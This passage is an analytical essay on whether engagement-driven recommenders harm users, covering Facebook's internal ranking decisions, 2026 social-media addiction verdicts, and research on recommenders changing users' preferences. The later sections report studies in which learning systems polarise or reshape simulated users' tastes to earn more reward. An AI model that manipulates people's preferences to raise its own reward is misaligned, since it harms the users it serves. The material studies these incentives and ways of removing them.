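| Ad-hiding experiment and simulation | Ads or subscription, and how much people use the service | The quality of the posts | Advertising leaves users better off |

In the ad-hiding study, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ask whether people would rather see ads or pay for the same feed. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether ads lead people to buy things they later regret, at prices the ads have raised. People could prefer a free feed with ads and still lose money on what it advertises. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say that their comparison holds content quality constant, and they cite their own research on toxicity as a reason to think advertising might lower that quality.

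For recommender harms, the important question is whether a subscription platform would choose different posts from an ad-funded one. In the example of the toxic post, an ad-funded platform earns 20% more by showing it, because the user stays for 12 minutes instead of 10. A subscription platform earns nothing from the extra two minutes. The post lowers the feed's value to the user from 50 to 42, which reduces the most the platform can charge, so it does better to leave the post out.

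This advantage depends on subscribers judging correctly what the feed is worth to them. Subscribers who renew from habit, or who forget their bad experiences with the feed when the bill arrives, give the platform no reason to prevent those experiences. The advantage could also be small. Most users in the simulation preferred ads to a fee, so the benefit of better content would have to outweigh what they would lose by paying or leaving. Neither study estimates that benefit.

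### When engagement fell and revenue rose

A test at Facebook shows that engagement and revenue can move in opposite directions, although arguments about advertising often assume that more engagement means more revenue. In February 2018, a researcher all but switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users, according to a leaked internal report described in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021).

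According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm, It Made Everyone's Experience Worse*, which quotes Kantrowitz at length, engagement dropped significantly and users hid 50% more posts. They saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, posts that Facebook normally demoted heavily because of complaints about quality. Yet Facebook earned more from these users because they scrolled further in search of something interesting and saw more ads.

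In the profit formula, scrolling adds to revenue, while likes and comments add to it only if they make people scroll more, now or later. In the toxicity experiment, less toxic feeds reduced scrolling and clicks on Facebook, but there was only weak evidence that they reduced reactions and posts. A platform that judged toxic content by likes alone might therefore have concluded that it hardly mattered.

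Facebook did not switch the ranking off for everyone after the test, which suggests it cared about more than the next few weeks of revenue. It may have wanted to spare its users a worse feed, or expected them to leave eventually. Techdirt notes that the extra revenue might not have lasted as people gave up on the service.

Other tests of less personalised feeds have found that people use them less. Raw Story's *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* reports that people in Meta-backed research published in *Science* spent less time on the platforms after losing their ranked feeds. Twitter's experiments and the trial in India gave similar results. The 2018 rise in revenue may therefore have been temporary, caused by people searching harder for good posts. Even so, it shows that a feed can be worse for users and more profitable, at least for a while, without being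 more engaging.

### Services without advertising

If advertising causes the harm, services funded by subscriptions or donations should cause less of it. Direct evidence on this is scarce. The subscription results above come from a model and a simulation, and neither measures how often subscribers regret the time they spent or see toxic posts.

Comparing existing services wouldn't settle the question, because they differ in too many other ways. Mastodon, a social network run largely by volunteers and non-profit groups, carries no advertising, but its main feed is chronological. If its users saw less outrage than Facebook's, either the lack of advertising or the chronological feed could explain it. Netflix ranks what it offers and built its business on subscriptions, but it shows professional films and series, so it has few angry posts from strangers to recommend. Its shift from ratings to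 viewing data also suggests that companies funded by subscriptions can still be tempted to treat behaviour as a measure of value.

The distinction between subscription and advertising models is also fading. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 industry report on video streaming services that sell plans with and without ads, in which 46% of subscriptions were to plans with ads. Although these subscribers pay a fee, the service still profits when they watch more.

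Meta's paid, ad-free option in Europe might offer a better comparison, because subscribers and non-subscribers use the same service. People choose their own plan, so a fair test would require Meta to give free ad-free subscriptions to randomly chosen users. But if Meta ranked posts for them as it does for everyone else, the experiment would only repeat the ad-hiding study. To learn whether advertising affects which posts it shows, Meta would also have to let a separate team rank the feed for those users, and judge that team by how many of the users later chose to pay.

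## What company records show about knowledge and choice

Outside researchers ran the experiments that hid toxic posts, so Facebook had no decision to make. Facebook's internal records are better evidence of motive because a few describe times when the company had a fix available and some idea of what it would lose by using it.

If a company pursued engagement only because it mistook engagement for what people value, it should change its recommender once it has a better measure, even if engagement falls modestly. A company with a conflict of interest will weigh that change against what it would lose.

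A refusal can still have an innocent explanation, because the company may take the fall in engagement to mean that people lost something they wanted. That would again be proxy error.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments whose results Facebook staff posted on the company's internal network in November 2020. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts in the feed.

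People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each visit a session, and its executives watch the number of sessions closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," staff wrote in the summary, so the team tried a second version. It demoted more posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

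Some invented numbers show what such a choice reveals. Suppose the strong version removes 10 units of harm and costs 1% of sessions, while the weak version removes 6 units and costs nothing. If removing one unit of harm is worth w percent of sessions to the company, it prefers the weak version when

6w > 10w − 1, or w < 0.25

The choice therefore sets an upper limit on the share of sessions the company would give up to reduce harm. A company would choose the weak version if it cared almost nothing about harm, but also if it valued preventing each unit of harm at a fifth of a percent of its sessions. Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions actually fell or how much harm each version removed, so nobody can calculate Facebook's limit from their account.

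Still, the decision fits interest conflict better than proxy error. The staff had a measure they thought was working, and the only fault they named was the fall in sessions. But the survey asked about a post's effect on the world, and people may value seeing a post they think is bad for the world, such as a video of a politician lying. The test is therefore better evidence of a conflict between Facebook and society than between Facebook and the reader. The fall in sessions might also have been temporary, as it was when Facebook cut notifications, in which case rejecting the strong version would have been shortsighted even on commercial grounds.

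Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. He added that the people who had spoken to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. Because he said "solely," his denial does not rule out time spent as one reason among several, which would be enough for interest conflict.

Facebook had a tool for demoting "hate bait", meaning posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves, but used it only in groups. Two people with knowledge of the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had found the tool would mainly affect right-wing publishers if Facebook also used it on pages. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this. He said that the tool could punish publishers unfairly for their followers' comments, and that spammers could abuse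 it to reduce a page's reach. If the two insiders were right, Facebook was protecting itself from a political backlash. That is also a conflict of interest, but a different source of revenue would not remove it.

After the American election that month, Facebook also temporarily gave more weight to its secret quality scores for news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent. Facebook therefore had a quality measure to which it normally gave little weight. It is hard to say why the company ended the change without knowing how it affected sessions.

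### The boost for posts likely to travel

The second decision concerned a ranking rule that came from Facebook's 2018 overhaul of News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz reconstruct it from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. The overhaul aimed to increase "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and Facebook measured its success in points. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned thirty. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected.

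Like X's 2023 weights, these points favoured posts that started arguments over posts that people merely liked.

Facebook had two reasons for the overhaul. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Internal memos show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually leave. After the overhaul, time spent fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. So at the start, the company could reasonably have believed that MSI was good for both its users and itself.

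Later evidence made that belief harder to hold. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the change to the ranking. Other researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

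Staff traced part of the problem to a component called downstream MSI. It raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could move up because strangers were likely to argue about it several reshares later. This makes more sense as a way to increase total interaction, and it is hard to defend as an estimate of what the person looking at the feed would value.

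In early tests, reducing the boost for posts about civic matters and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed removing the boost more widely. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he did not think the company could "go broad". He was open to testing the idea, but she added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

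The memo is stronger evidence than the sessions test because it concerns the chief executive and states the condition in advance. Facebook would not adopt the fix if it reduced MSI, the engagement metric, by more than some small amount, whatever else it achieved. The memo doesn't define "material", and it is Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg said. MSI was also the company's official measure of worthwhile interaction, so Zuckerberg could have been defending what he thought was valuable to users, though that reading seems generous after two years of warnings from his own researchers.

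Facebook's exceptions also suggest that it weighed harm against engagement. It removed the boost for the subjects where false posts could do the most damage, and acted early in countries at risk of violence. A company that gave harm no weight would have had no reason to do this, except perhaps to avoid scandal.

*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook post, describes a plan to go further in such countries. One group of users would lose the downstream boost for all content, because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there. A second group would get a limit on how fast reshared posts could spread, and a third would get a limit on how far down a reshare chain they could travel. Together, the three groups would cover 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States for one month, with another 1% as a control. The team planned to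 track inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and sessions, and intended all three changes for use in crises. The post gives no results.

In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement metrics for sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. He added that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone's point is fair, but it doesn't explain why Facebook kept the boost for so long. The announcement came about sixteen months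 after Stepanov's memo and followed heavy public criticism, so it could reflect either a change of mind or outside pressure.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

The first jury verdict on social media addiction came in Los Angeles in March 2026, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as K.G.M. or Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

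American law limited what the jury could consider. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. They argued that these features led to longer and less intentional use. The claim that the apps were defective products never reached the jury, because the court decided that social media platforms are not products (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*).

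So the jurors had to decide whether the companies had designed their services carelessly, whether the companies should have foreseen the harm, and whether the carelessness contributed to it. The jurors split 10–2 on these questions, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. They also found that both companies had failed to adequately warn of the danger.

A jury could find a company negligent if it honestly mistook compulsive viewing for enjoyment but should have known that its design was dangerous. The diagnosis would still be proxy error. The jury's further finding that both companies acted with malice is harder to reconcile with an honest mistake. It implies that most of the jurors thought the companies knew enough to act differently. It doesn't imply that anyone wanted to hurt Kaley, because in California malice can mean a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

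The verdict is much less informative about how the harm came about. Negligence does not require the defendant to be the only cause of an injury (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, but these shares had to add up to 100%, so they don't measure how much of Kaley's suffering came from other parts of her life. The jurors also didn't have to say whether the apps misread what she wanted, profited from her compulsion or gave her a new craving. Any of these could make a design a substantial factor in her harm.

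The companies argued that Kaley kept watching because of the content, not the scrolling mechanism, according to the law site LexBlog. This is the user-demand explanation used as a legal defense. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled before the trial that Meta could make this argument to the jury. But she also wrote in her order for the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) that Kaley had offered evidence that features drawing users into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor. Content and design are difficult to separate because autoplay only holds people if the next video appeals to them, and the recommender chooses that video.

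In June, Kuhl rejected the companies' attempts to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* predicts that they will argue that Section 230 protects them and that the evidence did not show that particular features caused K.G.M.'s injuries.

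### Two verdicts in New Mexico

The state of New Mexico won two cases that dealt more directly with what Meta knew. In the first, the state alleged that weak protections had let predators find and exploit children. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that jurors found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jurors set a penalty of $375 million in March, and in August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the platforms. Meta said it would appeal and that it had been open about how hard it is to find and remove bad actors and harmful content.

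In the second case, a jury found that Meta had wilfully misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. The judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, and found that Facebook had continued to make its promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. The judge's order also quotes a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it."

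Meta replied that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. The state's attorney general said that Meta had signalled that it would appeal, which could take three or four years.

These findings are very direct evidence of knowledge, but most of the matters at issue were not ranking decisions. Hiding a problem from the public shows that a company knows about the problem and expects the news to hurt the company. The company may still be unable to fix the problem, or may be quietly trying to. A record of Meta rejecting a particular change to the feed because of its cost would be more useful for telling the three diagnoses apart than a misleading promise.

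### Trials that ended in settlements

Later cases produced testimony but no verdicts. In August, Meta went on trial in federal court in Oakland over claims that it had deliberately designed features to addict children and hidden the danger. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that about a week later Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states. The deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The settlement is little evidence of whether the states were right, because Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, and even a company confident of winning might pay to avoid a small risk of that.

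Tennessee's separate trial also ended in a settlement, a record for the state according to Hall (2026) in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*. The state's attorney general had told jurors that Meta's own research revealed harms to teenagers but that the public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*).

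Witnesses in the two trials disagreed about whether safety costs Meta money. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in Oakland that Meta consistently put profit before safety, and that if people step away from the product, "they are not going to make any money." In Tennessee, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. Each could be right about some safety measures, since sending fewer notifications eventually increased use of Facebook, while hiding toxic posts reduced it.

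Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist said the company's goal was more teen sessions, not more time in the app, though he admitted that time had also been rising. A sessions target gives the company less reason to prolong a single binge, but it still rewards getting a teenager to check the app forty times a day. Sessions were also the metric that led Facebook's team to look for an alternative to the stronger demotion in 2020.

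A second Los Angeles trial, of Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, ended in settlements with the two young plaintiffs. Meta settled in October, as CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026) reports. Snap settled on 2 November, during jury selection, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). Many similar claims remain. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP counted more than 10,000 from individuals and 800 from school districts before the summer's settlements.

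### How leaks and lawsuits select documents

Someone chose each of these documents because it made a point. A fix that Facebook adopted without argument would rarely interest a newspaper, so leaked records probably make refusals look more common than they were. In court, each side's lawyers look for the sentences that most help their case. Communications protected by attorney-client privilege may never appear. The judge in Oakland raised concerns about how Meta was handling that privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

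In a company with tens of thousands of employees, people hold widely different views about its products. Roose and colleagues describe idealists at Facebook who wanted to limit divisive content and pragmatists who feared for its growth. A worried memo from a data scientist shows that at least one person had noticed a problem, but not that the people in charge had read the memo or agreed with it. Approvals and refusals are better evidence of what the company wanted, especially when they come with a reason.

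A complete list of proposed ranking changes would be better still, if it included each change's predicted effect on harm and on sessions and the company's decision. If Facebook regularly rejected changes that reduced sessions by more than, say, 0.1%, however much harm they prevented, that would be strong evidence of interest conflict. If it often accepted such reductions, the two famous refusals would look like exceptions. Courts could obtain such a list, but neither side in a lawsuit has much reason to ask for cases that weaken its argument.

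### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Critics of these lawsuits say the scientific premise is weak. Heavy use and distress often go together, but teenagers may turn to their phones because they are already unhappy. Nobody can observe how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram. Meta and other companies have argued throughout the litigation that the evidence does not reliably show that their platforms, or particular features, cause mental illness. A Meta safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*.

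The criticism is serious for anyone who wants to treat the Los Angeles verdict as a scientific finding. Twelve jurors judged one person's history after hearing from lawyers on both sides, and two of the jurors disagreed with the central conclusions.

The plaintiffs did not have to prove clinical addiction, however. The negligence question was whether careless design had contributed substantially to Kaley's injuries, and a design could do that by encouraging compulsive use that falls short of a clinical disorder. Acknowledging "problematic use" is also a kind of admission, since people can lose sleep, or regret most of their evenings, without meeting any definition of addiction. The two Facebook decisions don't depend on whether any user was addicted. Facebook preferred a weaker demotion that kept its sessions up, and Zuckerberg limited how much the company would give up for a safer ranking.

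The word matters most for preference shaping. If a feed only exploits an impulse people already have, removing the feed should end most of the problem, but a habit the feed created might persist for some time. Jurors did not have to distinguish between the two, but researchers can do so by changing how much people use an app and measuring how much they want to use it later.

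## How a recommender can change what people want

A feed can change what people want in three ways. Exposure may change their tastes as a side effect, past use may make the app harder to resist, or the recommender may make people easier to satisfy because it benefits from doing so. Only the third requires a system that benefits from the change.

### Three routes to a changed taste

**Exposure** changes tastes when seeing something makes a person like it more. Let w be the chance that a viewer clicks on a certain type of post. A simple rule is that each time the feed shows that type,

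wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + a, up to some ceiling

and w otherwise stays the same. If people tire of a topic, a is negative.

**Habit formation** raises the pull of the app itself. Suppose a person carries a stock of habit h, which fades by a tenth each day and grows with the minutes they use the app, u:

uₜ = b + 0.05hₜ

hₜ₊₁ = 0.9hₜ + uₜ

Suppose a person would spend 10 minutes a day on a platform without any habit, and habit gradually doubles that to 20. If autoplay adds 5 minutes to the time they would spend without the habit, daily use climbs to 30. When the platform turns autoplay off, use drops to 25 at once, and the remaining 5 extra minutes take about two weeks to halve. The person may never have thought the extra time worthwhile, so habit can strengthen what they feel drawn to without changing what they value.

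**Optimization** uses the same rule for tastes as exposure, but now the recommender chooses posts to maximise

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step, such as a click, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Because today's post changes tomorrow's tastes, and tomorrow's tastes affect tomorrow's clicks, the system can earn more by changing the user.

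Suppose a viewer clicks on half of all gardening posts, however many they see. They click on 40% of outrage clips at first, but each clip they see raises that chance by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. Over ten posts, gardening gets 5 clicks on average and outrage gets 7.5. A system that counts only the next click (γ = 0) shows gardening, because 50% is more than 40%. A system that counts clicks on all ten posts equally (γ = 1) shows outrage from the start, because it gets fewer clicks at first but more in total.

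The one-click system has no incentive to cultivate a taste for outrage, but it can do so by accident. If it shows two outrage clips to find out what the viewer likes, the chance of a click on the next one rises to 60%. The viewer is now more likely to click on outrage than on gardening, so the system keeps showing outrage until the chance reaches 90%. The viewer ends up with the same tastes as under the far-sighted system, so we can't tell from those tastes alone which system produced them.

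### Preference amplification

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical case for this kind of accident. In its model, the recommender estimates a user's tastes, uses the estimate to predict how likely the user is to like each item, favours items with high predictions, and corrects the estimate after each response. The user's tastes also drift, so that if the system predicts that the user leans towards an item, they like it somewhat more than predicted, and if it predicts that they lean against it, they like it somewhat less.

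The system's predictions therefore never catch up with the user's preferences. When the system predicts a 62% chance that a moderately sensitive user will like an item, the true chance is 79%. Once the prediction has risen to 79%, the true chance is 85%. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary enough, the process could stop changing only at the point where the system predicts that the user has no preferences. Even a slight initial leaning moves it away from that point.

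The researchers also simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items in which 1% were "problematic". Users who leaned towards such items received more and more of them, even when the researchers cut the problematic share of the catalogue to 0.1%. Users reached the problematic items through ordinary items that resembled them.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that exposure always strengthens an existing leaning, which would not hold for people who got bored. The recommender's design also matters. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed an algorithm designed for fixed tastes in a setting where recommendations pull users' tastes towards the recommended items. Under some conditions the algorithm still learned what the population liked, but versions that spent less time trying other items could polarise users.

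Kalimeris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users who had seen borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they cut the ranking scores of such videos by 90%. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% compared with a control group of the same size.

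The experiment shows that a feed can recommend too much of one kind of content, but it did not measure users' tastes. Users who had never much liked the videos would probably have responded the same way, so proxy error explains the result as well as preference shaping does.

### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

A system trained only on the next click gets no credit for later clicks. If an outrage clip makes the viewer more responsive tomorrow, training credits tomorrow's click to tomorrow's post. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when acting on it would improve a system's performance but the system learns as if the incentive were absent. They warn that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive even if the measure of success stays the same.

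They demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round an agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns it an extra half point now but loses it a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should always defect, and ordinary agents nearly always learned to. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. Those that happened to cooperate scored higher in later rounds, so the training copied them.

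The team found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where users grew more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so they showed only that selection among systems made the drift worse.

A platform's A/B tests could work in much the same way. Each ranking model may train only on the next click, but engineers who keep the version with the most engagement after several weeks will favour versions that have moved users' tastes in a profitable direction. This pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from training directly on long-run reward, because engineers choose among a limited number of versions that differ for many other reasons.

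### Testing whether influence is a means to reward

Whether a system has an incentive to change its users depends on what determines its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents this as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path of arrows leads from the recommendation to the user's opinions and on to the reward, the system may have an "instrumental control incentive", meaning that it can gain reward by influencing those opinions. A reward based on clicks over many days creates such a path, but a reward for the immediate click on a single post doesn't, because any change the post makes to the user's opinions comes too late to affect that click.

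The diagram shows where an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. It also leaves out side effects, so a system can pass the test and still change people a great deal.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, so that the system would gain nothing by changing the user. The separate model must leave out the influence of earlier posts, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that the remedy can fail, depending on how the designers obtained that model. A frozen model also goes out of date, so someone who takes up politics on their own would keep getting a feed suited to their old interests.

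*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that removing a system's incentive to control one thing may achieve little if the system still has an incentive to control a proxy for it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change political opinions might still have an incentive to make people angry, with much the same result.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) removed the incentive to change users' tastes from the simulated news recommender that Krueger's team had built. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, and users' tastes drifted more slowly but didn't stop drifting. Even random recommendations moved tastes, because the simulated users became more interested in anything they saw. Accurate recommendations moved tastes faster because they showed the same topics more often.

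A stricter test is whether a system uses its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They call user tampering learnable if changing users' preferences could increase the system's reward. They say the system exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

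They showed such exploitation in a simulation with five kinds of user and three sources of political posts. The system made 30 recommendations to each user. One strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of all others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users keener on their own side, until they clicked on as many as 75% of its posts.

For left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists, whose tastes the system could not change, mostly got centrist posts.

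A cruder system that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source performed nearly as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since their system repeatedly learned to polarise users for little gain. But the result also suggests that a platform might lose little by preventing tampering, at least in this setting. The simulation shows that an algorithm can find a tampering strategy when one exists, but not that one exists for real users, because the researchers wrote the rule by which the simulated users became polarised.

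### Keeping changes within a safe range

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, co-written by Russell, describes four steps a platform could take to check a new recommender before releasing it.

1. **Learn how preferences move.** The platform trains a model on records of what its feed offered people and what they chose. The model estimates each person's tastes from their history, and it learns by predicting their next choice.
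2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The new system offers the modelled user a list, the model predicts a choice, and that choice joins the history. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how tastes would change.
3. **Define safe shifts.** The researchers use two reference points, the tastes a person started with and the tastes they would develop under random recommendations. They call the second a natural shift, since a random feed has no aim.
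4. **Penalise departures.** The platform trains the recommender to choose items that score well by the person's current tastes and by both reference points.

The users who now rate an outrage clip 5 and a how-to video 3 first rated them 1 and 4. Suppose a random feed would have left those first ratings unchanged. If the three standards (current ratings, first ratings and ratings under a random feed) count equally, the clip scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the how-to video scores 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. The how-to video ranks higher, although users now prefer the clip.

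The table gives the average total score of the items that simulated users chose.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run reward, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run reward, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

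Without a penalty, the long-run system got the most engagement, which scores users' choices by their current tastes. It did so by drawing users towards tastes that made their choices easier to predict. Judged by their original tastes, those choices were worth nothing. The next-choice system moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-run system kept users much closer to both reference points but lost 30% of its engagement. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a platform would probably disagree.

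The improvement in the last two columns is partly circular, because the penalised systems were trained on those scores. The researchers also deliberately gave the simulated users tastes that a system optimising for the long run would gain by changing. The method assumes that the platform knows how tastes turn into choices, though it still worked fairly well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

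Those results also came from systems with access to the simulated users' true tastes. A real platform would have to rely on the model from the first step. That model overestimated the total of the three scores for the harmful system, the unpenalised long-run recommender, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. It still ranked the penalised system well above the unpenalised one.

A random feed is also a questionable baseline for what is natural, because it shows what creators upload, and creators have often adapted to what the existing recommender rewards. The researchers offer it only as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and they accept that their penalty will sometimes block harmless changes.

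### Long-run rewards in deployed recommenders

When these papers appeared between 2020 and 2022, much of the concern was about what reinforcement learning might do if platforms relied on it. Some platforms now reward their recommenders for what users do later, so the incentive exists in practice.

The clearest case is a system at Kuaishou, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*. The system estimates the value of all future interactions between a viewer and a creator, even those far apart in time. It counts clicks, longer views, follows and gifts, and uses the estimate to adjust how high the creator's videos rank. A viewer who grows attached to a creator brings more reward later, so a recommendation can raise the reward by changing the viewer's tastes. Li and colleagues report that the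 system increased both user satisfaction and the company's profits in A/B tests.

Other systems look ahead only to the end of a session. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a reinforcement learning system with one that considered one step at a time, in a test with 40 million users of a video platform. The reinforcement learning system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. One session may be too short to change anyone's lasting tastes, but the system could still increase viewing by changing a person's mood or drawing them into a topic.

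A platform can create the same incentive without reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest gives a recommendation credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, with more credit for those that come sooner. Pinterest uses such rewards in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. Wang and colleagues chose them because these actions tend to precede return visits, and because full reinforcement learning is still hard to run at this scale, since it needs a lot of data and must choose among an enormous number of items.

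A recommender can use reinforcement learning to maximise the immediate response, so the technique does not always imply a long horizon. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that uses reinforcement learning and handles about a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's main apps. That figure shows how common the technique has become, but not how far ahead the system optimises.

Nobody knows whether any of these systems exploits the incentive, because watching time would rise whether a system showed people better videos or changed what they like. The comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose would answer the question, but it requires training a second system on users whose tastes recommendations cannot change. No such users exist, so a company would have to simulate them. Russell's more specific claim, that recommenders make people more predictable, would also need evidence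 that the feed made people's choices more predictable.

### When a changed taste counts as harm

Teachers and critics change people's tastes too, often on purpose. A student who takes a course on jazz may grow bored with songs they used to love, and few would call that harm. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They therefore distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, which would work against changes like the student's.

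Knowing that a recommender has an incentive to change what users want isn't enough to tell whether the change is harmful. A language app that earns more as its users come to enjoy reading has an incentive to change their tastes, and they may be happy with the result. A feed with no such incentive can still leave someone absorbed in videos they wish they had never seen. An incentive is still a reason to look for harm, because the system may favour whichever changes bring in reward, whether or not they are good for the user.

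Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers should not try to specify which preferences are desirable. In particular, they suggest it may be wrong for a company to rank one set of political views above another. Removing the recommender's incentive to change preferences avoids that choice, but anyone assessing whether a past change did harm still needs a standard to judge it by.

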